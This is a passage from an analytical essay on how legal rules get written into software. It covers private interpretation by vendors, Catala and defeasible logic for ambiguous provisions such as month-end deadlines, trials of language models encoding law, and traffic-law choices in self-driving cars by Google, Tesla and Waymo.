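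An engineer on a standards committee helps write something with legal effect, unlike a programmer at a software company. As in the FCC case, a public body must act before the private work counts. But companies can afford to send engineers to committee meetings more easily than consumer groups can, so even a standard the Commission has endorsed may reflect the industry's reading of the law.

### How a private reading takes hold

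A developer's reading of a law can govern people's conduct even if nobody gave the developer authority to interpret it. This happens most plainly through market share. When most employers in a trade buy the same payroll package, the package's definition of a companion determines what most of the trade's workers earn. The default settings in software libraries have a similar effect, because developers seldom change them and often do not know that a setting embodies a legal choice. Crafa (2022) points out in *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* that code is always more specific than the legal provision it implements, and that developers build their own interpretation into the extra detail.

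People can still go to court, as Crafa notes, for example if a program applies the wrong tax rate, but someone has to think the case is worth bringing. If a benefits program starts each claim a day late, and this costs 10,000 claimants £12 each, the total is £120,000. Yet no claimant will pay a lawyer to recover £12, and most will never notice. If the program starts claims a day early, claimants have even less reason to complain. Either way, no judge hears the question, and after ten years the program's rule may be the only one anyone in the office knows.

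A regulator that finally examines the question may then adopt the prevailing practice as its standard. The large vendors have engineers who can explain that practice, and requiring anything else would force all of them to rebuild their products. The EU's standards system adopts industry practice openly and through a known procedure, but when a regulator consults the industry informally, nobody else gets to comment.

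### When courts adopt the industry's view

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how judges in US employment discrimination cases came to treat common practice as compliance, a process she called legal endogeneity. The civil rights laws of the 1960s were vague about what employers had to do, so employers set up anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices to show that they were doing something. No statute required most of these. As the policies spread, lawyers told employers that having them would offer protection in court, then argued the same thing to judges, many of whom had once represented or helped to run large organisations. Eventually judges began to treat the existence of a policy as a sign that the employer had not discriminated.

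In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring only when the judge used a policy as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the policy worked. They did not count *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986) as deference. In that case, a company refused a promotion to a woman married to another employee, under a rule against nepotism. The court read the rule, found that the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there, and ruled for her.

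*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) reports that this kind of uncritical deference became more common. In the district courts, where cases begin, it appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the study found it in no opinions before 1980 and in almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

In Krieger and colleagues' statistical model, an employee's odds of winning even partially were about two-thirds lower for each employer's policy that the judge accepted without scrutiny. An employee with the sample's average chance of 43% would drop to about 20%. The effect was nearly as large as when a judge examined a policy and found it adequate, and judges accepted nearly twice as many policies without scrutiny as they examined and approved.

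Krieger and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that judges had already decided for the employer and mentioned the policy as an afterthought. The pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held in rulings on whether to end a case before trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. These results do not prove that the policies caused the employees' losses, since employers with policies may also have had better cases in ways that the model missed. Some policies do reduce discrimination, particularly those that set concrete targets and make someone accountable for them. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's later book, identifies the conditions under which symbolic measures might work as a question for future research.

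Edelman's evidence concerns personnel policies, so applying it to software is an inference, though a plausible one. A vague duty leads vendors to build a compliance feature, customers buy it because their competitors have it, and an expert witness tells a judge that the whole industry uses it. *Loper Bright* would not prevent this, because it forbids judges to defer to agencies on questions of law, and the judges in Edelman's sample were mostly deciding questions of fact, such as whether an employer had meant to discriminate. A judge who would never accept the Labor Department's reading on trust might still accept a certificate from a widely used compliance program. The remedy, as *McDowell* shows, is to examine what the rule says and how the company has applied it.

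### Four positions on authority

Scholars disagree about what standing a coded reading should have, and some of the disagreement comes from their having different programs in mind.

Bennion and Diver hold that only courts may settle what a law means. Diver worries that a government that both writes and codes a rule also gets to decide how it applies. Promising to keep a person involved doesn't solve this, because the coders decide where that person's discretion begins. Diver concludes that coded law should never have legal effect of its own.

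Courts rule late and only when somebody sues, so a developer with a release due on Friday gets no help from knowing that a judge may rule years later. Even then, as Diver concedes, a coder has to interpret the judgment to put it into the program, which raises the same problem again. Still, courts can have the final say without developers having to wait for it. If the coder misreads the judgment, an affected person can go back to court, an option nobody has when a reading has legal effect in its own right. The position is sound on who should settle a dispute but gives almost no guidance on what to do before one arises.

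In a 2021 study of legislation as code in New Zealand, Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes argue that a coded version of a law is one interpretation of it, not a translation. On this view, people need no special authority to code a law, just as they need none to write a textbook. Several groups could code the same Act and compare results.

Diver agrees with this view but thinks it overlooks how little choice some users have. A reader can put down one textbook and pick up another, whereas a person filling in a benefits form sees only one interpretation and has little chance to question it. Better labelling would help somewhat. Matthew Waddington, who drafts legislation, distinguishes programs that answer "what does the act say" from those that answer "what are my rights", and a site can tell users which kind it offers. But a label doesn't help claimants if the agency pays whatever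 the program calculates. The view therefore suits advice websites and research tools but fits payment systems poorly.

Andrew Le Sueur, a British scholar of public law, proposes that lawyers treat the application that runs a payment system as the law and bring it under democratic control like other legislation. In his view, the application, rather than the text of the statute, will regulate the relationship between citizen and state. Britain's experience with Universal Credit, a major welfare benefit, supports this view. According to Diver, the Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, found that the benefit's software applied interpretations that departed from the legislation. The software also left staff no room for sensible exceptions, such as accepting some claims early.

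Calling the application law could make matters worse, however. If the program is the law, a claimant can no longer argue that it misapplies the law, which was the charity's complaint. Parliament also has no time to debate every software update. The best answer to the first objection is that courts could treat a program like other forms of legislation, a comparison Le Sueur makes. British courts can already strike down a minister's regulations that go beyond the parent Act. The second objection is stronger, and suggests that legislators or the public should review a list of the legal choices in a program instead of its code. One way to do this would be to require that those choices be published for comment. Le Sueur's case is much weaker for private software that people can decline to use.

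The last position is that firms may legitimately interpret the law first, because someone has to act before a court does. Taxpayers and drivers already interpret the law for themselves, and forbidding a software company to do so would prevent it from offering the software.

A taxpayer who misreads the tax code pays the penalty personally, whereas a software company interprets the law for other people, whose interests may differ from its own. The payroll vendor's customers are home-care businesses, which save money whenever the program marks a worker as exempt. The workers did not choose the program and may not know it exists. The reasoning of *Carter Coal* applies here even though the doctrine doesn't, because the vendor, like the coal producers, has a stake in the outcome.

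Someone has to interpret an unclear rule first, and the vendor often knows the rules better than its customers do. The vendor is therefore justified in adopting a provisional reading, provided it follows any court or agency that has addressed the question, asks for guidance when none has, and does not decide doubtful cases by what saves its customers money. The vendor cannot choose its own reading of "companionship services", because the Secretary of Labor has the power to define the term and the vendor's job is to code that definition.

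## Writing a disputed reading into code so that it can be checked

A developer's provisional reading will sometimes turn out to be wrong. Someone else then has to find it in the program, learn who chose it and why, and replace it without breaking the code around it. This is much easier if the developer has prepared for the change.

Suppose a statute gives new parents a grant if they claim "within one month" of the birth, and allows the benefits office to pay a late claim if the parent had "good cause". A child is born on 31 January 2026 and the parent claims on 1 March. There is no 31 February, so the programmer has to decide whether the month ended on 28 February, which makes the claim late, or on 1 March, which makes it on time.

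### Five ways to code an unclear provision

| Option | What happens to the claim of 1 March | Main cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one reading | The program refuses it, if the programmer picked 28 February | People outside the team may never notice the choice | The programmer |
| Make the reading a named setting | The result depends on the setting | Someone must choose the value and test each one | Whoever controls the setting |
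| Compute every reading | The program finds that the results differ and flags the claim | Someone still has to resolve the conflict | Whoever writes the rule for conflicts |
| Ask the user | The parent states whether the claim is in time | The parent may not know, and gains from one answer | The parent |
| Send it to a person | An official rules on the claim | Delay, staff time and uneven answers | The official |

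A named setting keeps the choice in one place, with the reasons beside it:

```
month_end_rounding = DOWN    # 31 January + 1 month = 28 February
# Provision:      "within one month" of the birth
# Other reading:  UP (1 March)
# Authority:      none yet; we wrote to the agency on 2 February
# Chosen by:      head of benefits policy
# Review:         when the agency replies
```

If a court later holds that the month ends on 1 March, the developer changes one word. The program should also record which value it used for each decision, because otherwise the office will struggle to find the parents it wrongly refused. But too many settings make the program hard to test. Ten settings with two values each give 1,024 combinations, and few teams will test them all.

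Computing every reading creates less work than one might expect. In a year without a leap day, only seven birth dates have no matching date in the following month: 29, 30 and 31 January, and the 31st of March, May, August and October. For a child born on one of those dates, the two readings disagree only about claims made on a single day. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) describes s(LAW), a research language that works this way, returning several answers depending on how one resolves the ambiguities.

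When the answers conflict, the program needs another rule to choose between them. Monat and colleagues suggest giving claimants the more favourable result, which they say fits the general principle behind French social security law. A developer in another country can't simply borrow that rule, because adopting it is also a legal decision.

Asking the user works for facts, such as the date of birth, but works badly for questions of law. In the bankruptcy experiment, for example, six teams left debtors to judge their own "undue hardship". An official should decide whether there is "good cause", because the statute leaves that decision to the office. But if the program rejects every late claim before the parent can explain the delay, no official will consider the reason.

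### A rule, an exception and a priority

In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts arrive. Legal rules often don't work like that. A late claim fails, but the answer may change once the office learns that the parent was in hospital. A defeasible rule allows for this, because its conclusion holds only if no exception or stronger rule applies. Defeasible deontic logic adds obligations, prohibitions and permissions, so a coder can write down what the office must, must not or may do:

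```
R1:  the claim is late                               =>  the office must not pay
R2:  the claim is late and the parent had good cause =>  the office may pay
R2 > R1
```

If the claim is late and nobody has shown good cause, only R1 applies and the office must not pay. If the parent was in hospital and an official accepts this as good cause, both rules apply and they conflict. The last line gives R2 priority, so the office may pay. Without that line, the system would reach neither conclusion.

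*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) explains the reasoning behind such a result. The system starts with a rule that supports a conclusion and collects every rule that supports the opposite. It must then defeat each opposing rule by showing either that its conditions are not met or that it has lower priority. In the paper's example, from Australian copyright law, a permission for fair dealing in research overrides a ban on reproducing someone else's literary work. The logic also has strict rules, which allow no exceptions, and "defeaters", which block a conclusion without establishing its opposite. A coder could use a defeater to stop a refusal while the date of birth is in dispute, without committing the office to pay.

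A lawyer who thinks the exception is too generous can challenge R2 or the priority line and leave R1 alone. But the logic can't determine which rule should prevail. The grant statute makes clear which rule prevails, whereas two conflicting statutes may not.

The same paper tested whether people write such rules consistently. Eight law students in Dhaka worked in two groups of four on the Australian Copyright Act. While the researchers monitored them, the groups' rules matched 86.7% of the time. When the groups worked independently, their rules matched 18% of the time, or 37.5% after the researchers matched rules that differed in wording but not in meaning. The independent work covered different sections, including the exceptions for fair dealing, so harder material may explain part of the drop. The monitored groups may also have agreed because they had picked up the researchers' reading.

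### Following the statute clause by clause

A statute usually gives the general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes much later. Programmers tend to check for exceptions first and apply the general rule only if none fits, which makes the program hard to compare with the law. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a language that keeps the statute's order. The programmer copies in each paragraph of the law and writes the code for it directly underneath.

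Merigoux and colleagues' main example is the US tax exclusion for home sales, which also contains the widowed seller's two-year deadline. In Catala, the programmer defines the general limit of $250,000 under the paragraph of the statute that sets it, then defines the $500,000 limit for certain married couples under a later paragraph and labels it an exception. If the programmer forgets the label, both definitions apply to a qualifying couple and the program stops with an error. They regard such an error as a sign of either a programming mistake or a flaw in the law.

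Catala still has defaults that matter legally. A yes-or-no condition is false until some rule makes it true. If a programmer coded "good cause" as such a condition, the program would treat every late parent as lacking good cause until it was established, which in effect puts the burden of proof on the parent. The law may well require that, but somebody should check that it does.

Writing the code also exposes questions that a reader could miss. The home-sale exclusion requires two years of ownership and two years of use within a five-year period. The team had to establish whether the two periods must overlap (they need not) and how long a year is. A tax regulation defines a year as 365 days for this purpose, so the code requires 730 days.

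Merigoux and colleagues recommend that a lawyer and a programmer do this work side by side. They found that in French agencies, lawyers write a specification and programmers code from it, often without going back to the statute. According to interviews at one large administration, programmers then spent hours on the phone asking lawyers what the specification meant. Working in pairs avoids the hand-over that caused so many errors in the bankruptcy experiment, but it is slow. Four two-hour sessions with US tax lawyers covered about 15% of the home-sale section.

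The team, which worked closely with lawyers throughout, also coded the rules for French family benefits, which are set out in 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. Their test results matched those of the official online simulator. They then read the source code of OpenFisca, the open-source project that contains the simulator's rules, and found that it omitted an exception under which the income cap does not apply to families with one child in overseas territories. OpenFisca corrected the omission after they reported it. They had not found it by comparing results, presumably because their tests included no such family.

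### Why "add one month" is ambiguous

For the child born on 31 January 2026, the deadline could fall on any of four days. Rounding down gives 28 February and rounding up gives 1 March. If a month means 30 days, as it does under some rules, the deadline is 2 March. The Coreutils date tool gives 3 March, because it treats the non-existent 31 February as three days after 28 February. Under that method, a child born a day later, on 1 February, would have a deadline two days earlier.

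Monat and colleagues show that a seemingly harmless change to the code can alter the result. Adding two months to 31 March gives 31 May, but adding one month twice gives 30 May if the program rounds down and 1 June if it rounds up. A programmer who tidies up the calculation could move a legal deadline without knowing it. France's code of civil procedure does at least specify that deadlines are rounded down.

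Their date library for Catala stops with an error whenever a date needs rounding, unless the programmer has declared which way to round in that part of the program. The declaration should come with a legal reason, so it works much like the named setting for the grant.

Waiting for errors would leave some parents to discover the problem, so the researchers also built a tool that examines the code without running it. The tool works with ranges of days, months and years and the relationships between them, rather than trying dates one by one. It follows each calculation twice, once rounding up and once rounding down, and looks for dates on which the program's answer would differ. It can ignore rounding that has no effect. For example, if a program only checks whether a deadline falls before 15 March, rounding can't matter, because it only moves a date between the end of one month and the start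 of the next.

One calculation in French housing benefits adds two years to a date of birth and then goes back to the first day of the resulting month. For someone born on 29 February, the date two years later doesn't exist and has to be rounded. Rounding up gives 1 March, while rounding down gives 28 February, which the next step turns into 1 February. The choice of rounding therefore shifts the result by a month, and the program can give opposite answers throughout February depending on which is used.

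The researchers ran the tool on a Catala version of the housing benefit rules, about 20,000 lines long including the text of the law. It found two calculations that depended on rounding. Other calculations used durations from parts of the program that the tool could not yet analyze, so the researchers supplied the durations by hand and found 16 more. Ten of those could arise only for dates before 2023. In each case the tool gave hints about which dates caused the problem, and a developer could take these hints to the agency's lawyers. The agency runs different software, so the study doesn't show whether claimants have met the same problems.

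### Literal and purpose-based translation

Coders disagree about how far to look beyond a law's words to resolve an ambiguity. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a long tradition of literal translation. In the 1980s, a team turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program and reported "little difficulty" in resolving ambiguities. Some supporters of rules as code, the movement to publish or draft law in a form that computers can run, still favour a plain reading for rules that seem precise. Australian courts, however, read a statute's words in the light of their context and purpose, so a literal encoding can differ from what a court would decide.

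Burdon and colleagues translated an Australian Act and the regulator's guide to it into code. The Act requires financial firms to state which consumers each product is for, and it mixes precise rules with broad principles. To deal with its ambiguities, they adapted three "mindsets" from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword. A technocratic coder looks for a technological solution, a coherentist coder looks for consistency with the rest of the law, and a regulatory-instrumental coder looks for whatever serves the policy.

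For the grant's deadline, a technocratic coder might count a month as 30 days because that is easy to compute. A coherentist would find out how other benefit deadlines work. A regulatory-instrumental coder might choose 1 March because the grant exists to help parents. But the deadline presumably exists to keep out old claims, so purpose could support either date.

Burdon and colleagues conclude that complex legislation needs a combination of approaches. Witt and colleagues would have coders look briefly at context and purpose where these raise no doubt, and go through a full interpretive process where the provision is hard. Purpose-based translation is closer to what courts do, but it leaves more to the coder's judgement and is harder for anyone else to check. A coder who relies on purpose should therefore record the evidence for that purpose, such as a ministerial statement or an earlier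 judgment.

### When a language model writes the rule

Coding law by hand is tiring. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* mentions an anecdotal rate of four or five pages a day, with many coders burning out. Language models could speed up the work, but code that runs may still get the law wrong. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala. It found that 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid, which shows only that the code followed Catala's grammar. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), which tested models on legal reasoning, Claude never produced invalid code, yet 25.5% of its answers were wrong.

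A small trial in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how such errors can get past a reviewer. A model from January 2024 coded four short rules, and a reviewer at first accepted three of the programs even though they were wrong. One contained a check that was always true. The model also invented a function, but that error was easy to catch because the code would not run.

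Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, used a more demanding test. The Dutch government has an online portal that tells people whether they need a permit for activities such as building a wind turbine. GPT-5.1 wrote versions of 95 of the portal's decision models, and Graus could compare the results for 58 of them. Even when GPT-5.1 was given the questions and possible outcomes, its versions gave the same result as the originals in only 51% to 53% of test cases on average. A version of the wind turbine noise rules had nearly the same structure as the original but agreed with it 30% of the time. The average is somewhat harsh because rare combinations of answers count as much as common ones. For a third of the models, the best of five attempts matched the original completely. The originals are themselves the government's interpretation of the rules and could be wrong.

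Newer models have replaced those in these trials and will probably make fewer mistakes, but they won't remove real ambiguities. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models encode ten provisions of EU law as sets of yes-or-no conditions. They then used a solver, a program that searches for combinations of values that satisfy a logical formula, to find cases where one encoding gave "yes" and another "no". Of the 304 pairs of encodings with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case. One of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6, then turned selected disagreements into short stories that a lawyer could assess.

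One story concerned a system, for sale to the police, that infers people's race from their faces. Four models encoded the EU's AI Act so that it prohibited the system, and four others encoded it so that it did not. The encodings differed on whether an exception for law enforcement covers any police use or only data that the police acquired lawfully. The European Commission and civil society groups also read the exception differently from each other.

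A supplier using GPT-5.4 would have concluded that the ban did not apply, while one using Claude Opus 4.6 would have concluded that it did. The choice of model would have settled a contested legal question, much as the choice of date library settles a birthday. No model has authority to interpret the law, so the decision falls to whoever accepts the code, even if that person never realises there was a choice. A developer can reduce this risk by having several models encode the provision and taking the disagreements to a lawyer. Models that agree can still share a mistake, as can two developers who code a provision independently. Vernie and Grabmair found such a mistake in encodings of the rules on unfair contract terms, where two models had treated a single typical case as the whole definition. They had given the models only the article, without the guidance or case law that a lawyer would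 consult.

*Machina Pauliana* (2026) instead uses a hand-written Catala version of a Dutch insolvency rule, and a language model only applies the vague terms to each case, with the help of past judgments. For the grant, people would settle the deadline and the model would determine whether a hospital stay is good cause. The rule would be easy to check, but good cause is the one question that the statute gives to the office, so an official would still need to decide it.

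### Does readable code create false confidence?

People may trust code more than they should because they can read it. Merigoux and colleagues showed part of their Catala code to 18 law students who had never programmed, and planted an error in it by reversing a comparison. After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but five of the seven had missed the error. The students were French, though, and were reading US tax law, and Merigoux and colleagues find the result encouraging after a two-hour introduction.

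Mathematical proof can mislead in a similar way. The Catala team proved that a central step in translating Catala into an ordinary programming language preserves the program's meaning. If the programmer has misread the statute, the translation preserves the misreading too.

In *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, Sileno (2024) argues that nobody can be sure a formal version of a law is correct. He is responding to the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who warns that code can "fold enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke". Sileno proposes building in points where people can appeal against a decision and courts can overrule it.

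The students' mistake is a good reason for a lawyer to approve worked cases as well as read the program. Programs should still be easy to read, since the OpenFisca omission came to light only because outsiders could inspect the code. For a child born on 31 January, the worked cases would include claims on 28 February, 1 March and 2 March, each with and without good cause, which would immediately reveal a reversed comparison. If the office refuses the 1 March claim, its letter should state that it treated the month as ending on 28 February, so that the parent knows what to dispute.

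## Coding traffic law into driving software

A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second, so it can't wait for an official to resolve a doubtful point of traffic law, as a benefits office can with a doubtful claim. Its developers have to settle these points before it goes on the road. There are many, because some traffic rules are vague, some conflict in particular situations, and human drivers routinely break others.

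In Great Britain, the Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white centre line, if necessary and when the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a cyclist, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. The developer of a self-driving car still has to decide how long a vehicle must be still before it counts as stationary. If the threshold is two seconds, the car may pull out around traffic that is only queuing for a light, but if it is two minutes, the car will block the road while it waits. A cyclist riding at 11 mph falls outside the exception, so a small error in measuring the cyclist's speed can lead the car to overtake unlawfully.

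To handle hand signals, the software has to tell a police officer's wave from a passer-by's, and it needs a rule for how long an instruction lasts. In November 2026 Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, recalled its software over this kind of problem. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, something then temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. A human driver whom an officer has told to stop will normally stay put when a lorry passes between them, but software will do so only if its developers have written it to keep following an instruction after it loses sight of the person who gave it.

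### Fifty metres at 100 km/h

German traffic regulations require drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle in front that they can, as a rule, stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly, but they don't specify a distance. Driving instructors teach "half the speedometer", a gap in metres equal to half the speed in km/h, or 50 m at 100 km/h. Under the schedule of fines, the stiffer penalties above 80 km/h begin when the gap falls below a quarter of the speedometer reading, or 25 m at 100 km/h.

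A developer could copy the rule of thumb or calculate a distance from physics. The best-known calculation is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It gives the smallest gap at which the rear car will not hit the front car, provided both cars stay within certain assumed limits:

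```
d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)
```

- `d` is the minimum gap in metres, or zero if the result is negative.
- `v_r` and `v_f` are the speeds of the rear and front cars in metres per second.
- `ρ` is the rear car's response time in seconds.
- `a` is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time, in m/s².
- `b_r` is the least braking the rear car will then apply, in m/s².
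- `b_f` is the hardest the front car might brake, in m/s².

The formula assumes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third term is its braking distance from the slightly higher speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because the front car also moves forward while it stops.

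Suppose both cars are travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s² and the front car might brake at 8 m/s². The result then depends on how hard the developer assumes the rear car will brake.

| | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before braking | 14.1 m | 14.1 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 69.0 m | 103.5 m |
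| Less the front car's braking distance | 48.2 m | 48.2 m |
| Minimum gap | 34.9 m | 69.4 m |

Changing one assumption doubles the gap, and the 50 m rule of thumb lies between the two results. To get 50 m from the formula, the developer would have to assume that the following car brakes at about 4.9 m/s². The other values also affect the gap. If the front car might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the 35 m gap grows to about 45 m.

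Whether 35 m is "sufficient" depends partly on why the rule of thumb is 50 m. If the response time in the first calculation rises from half a second to a full second, which is closer to what a person needs, the gap comes to about 54 m. The rule of thumb therefore seems to allow for human reaction time. The German provision concerns the ability to stop, which supports a developer's argument that a quicker machine may follow more closely. But the quicker reaction only helps if the assumed braking of 6 m/s² holds on a wet road with worn tyres, and the driver in front may find a car 35 m behind alarming whoever is steering it. A German court could reasonably accept or reject the shorter gap.

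Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not claim to know the right parameter values, and they expected regulators to have a say in them. The engineering standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the assumptions a model of this kind should take into account but does not set the numbers either. If a manufacturer says its cars comply with RSS but does not publish its values, outsiders learn little about how closely the cars follow other vehicles.

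The choice also affects people outside the two cars. If every car is 5 m long and keeps a 35 m gap at 100 km/h, a lane carries 2,500 cars an hour. With a 69 m gap, it carries about 1,350. One cautious car makes no difference to a motorway, but a fleet that makes up a large share of the traffic could lengthen everyone's journey.

### Adding time to the rule

A minimum gap cannot be the whole rule, because another car may cut in and leave the gap too short through no fault of the driver behind. Temporal logic can deal with this. It adds terms such as "always" and "within the last three seconds" to ordinary logic. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues used it in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020) to write out German motorway rules, drawing on the traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. Their distance rule, much simplified,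 works like this:

```
always:  if a car is ahead in the same lane
         and it did not cut in during the last t seconds
         then the gap is at least d
```

Someone has to choose `t`. Suppose a car cuts in 20 m ahead at 100 km/h and the required gap is 35 m. To drop back 15 m in three seconds, the rear car must brake at about 3.3 m/s², which passengers and the driver behind will notice. Over ten seconds, it needs only 0.3 m/s², which it can achieve by easing off the accelerator. German law also forbids drivers to brake hard without a compelling reason, so a developer who enforces the gap too strictly by setting a short `t` may make the car breach that duty.

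Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Such checks are useful even when the driving software contains no explicit rule. Much of this software is now trained on recorded driving, so it may have no line of code that sets the following distance, but a monitor can still measure the gap the car keeps.

The legal scholar Henry Prakken doubts that formal rules can capture traffic law as a whole. In *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law* (2017), a study of Dutch law, he finds all the long-standing obstacles to putting law into logic, such as exceptions, conflicting rules, vague terms and the need for common sense. Dutch law also has a general ban on endangering or obstructing other road users. A developer can turn a following distance into a formula, but no list of formulas covers every way of endangering someone.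 For example, a car might pass a playground at a lawful speed, in the correct lane, just as a ball rolls into the road. A court could find the driving dangerous even though the car satisfied every specific rule.

Under his argument, the distance formula is still useful, but passing every formal check can't establish that a car drives lawfully. Failing a check doesn't settle the question either, because a driver who swerves over a solid line to avoid a child has broken a specific rule for a reason any court would accept.

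### Google's ten miles an hour

Google's self-driving cars were an early example of software programmed to break a clear rule. In 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, the lead software engineer on the project that later became Waymo, told Reuters that the cars would exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph when the traffic around them was speeding. He argued that driving more slowly than everyone else could be dangerous.

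Google decided that keeping up with traffic mattered more than obeying the speed limit. This was not a choice between two readings of the law, since a speed limit is about as clear as law gets. California's separate rule against blocking traffic by driving too slowly does not justify the decision, because it excuses drivers who are going slowly to comply with the law. Plenty of drivers make the same decision as Google, but they make it for one car and pay the fine themselves. The 10 mph figure also resembles the tolerance that programmers had to pick in the speeding-ticket experiment, but Google was choosing a tolerance for its own cars.

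A margin above the speed limit that seems sensible on a motorway may be indefensible in a school zone. In October 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began to consider a petition about Tesla's driverless taxis. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records the allegation that they exceed posted limits in active school zones, with four reported incidents in an estimated fleet of 1,000. The petitioner's evidence was three links to videos. Video can show that a car was speeding, but not whether an engineer allowed a margin above the limit or the software failed to recognise that the school zone was active.

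### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla left clearer evidence of its intentions. Its driver-assistance system, "Full Self-Driving (Beta)", once included a function for rolling through stop signs. The company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, lists seven conditions that had to be met before the car would do this. The driver had to have the function switched on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph with good visibility. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the system had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.

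The rolling stops were deliberate. The Drive reports that drivers who chose the "Average" or "Assertive" profile saw a notice that the car "may perform rolling stops". The seven conditions would be worth considering as a proposal to change the law, since they are meant to identify the junctions where a full stop achieves least. But most states require a full stop, and their legislatures had made no exception for empty junctions.

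Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the function by saying that "there were no safety issues" and that the car slowed to about 2 mph (Insurance Journal, 2022). The coded limit was nearly three times that speed. Tesla accepted in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* that entering a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision, though it knew of no crashes or injuries.

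Tesla's representatives met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function, according to Consumer Reports. The recall report that followed, dated 27 January, covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla switched the function off with a software update.

States enforce stop signs, but NHTSA, a federal agency, has power over safety defects, and federal law prohibits manufacturers from selling vehicles that have them. NHTSA ended Tesla's departure from state traffic law by treating it as a product defect. No court ruled on the point, and the agency did not have to wait for a crash.

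### A choice or a malfunction?

The rolling stop was a deliberate choice rather than a malfunction, because the software did what its engineers intended. Once someone with authority objects to a deliberate behavior, a company can switch it off in a day, but it has to find the cause of a malfunction before fixing it, and may misidentify that cause.

Later Tesla cases are harder to classify. In February 2023 the company recalled 362,758 vehicles. The reasons included that cars might drive straight on from a turn-only lane, stop incompletely or fail to follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023). In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into an estimated 2.88 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, involving 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Carrier Management (2025) reports that in six of the cases, a Tesla ran a red light and then crashed.

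It's hard to imagine an engineer choosing to run red lights, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) accordingly treats the matter as one of capability, asking how well the system detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. The cause of an incomplete stop is less obvious. It might be a coded threshold, poor detection of the sign, or training on human drivers, who often roll through stop signs. In the last case no engineer chose the behaviour, but the software isn't malfunctioning in the usual sense, because it is reproducing what it learned. Once the company notices the behaviour and leaves it in place, it is as much the company's choice as the seven conditions were.

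### Waymo and the school buses

When a school bus in the United States stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and other drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for school buses. The company explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

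Waymo had designed its cars not to impede "priority vehicles", a group that included public buses and school buses. It had also designed them to stop for a school bus. Each aim is sensible, but they can conflict, much like the two rules for late claims in the previous section. In simplified form:

```
R1:  the car is impeding a priority vehicle     =>  move on
R2:  a school bus has its stop arm extended     =>  stay stopped
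```

If a car waiting behind a stop arm classified itself as in the bus's way, it could give R1 priority over R2 and drive past. The fix, in effect, was a rule that R2 takes priority (`R2 > R1`).

The conflict had been in the design for some time, but it caused this behaviour only after a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. With the new predictions, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software began to classify it as impeding the bus. The new forecasting method had changed how the cars applied a traffic law, and a reviewer who looked only at the code for school buses would probably have missed this effect.

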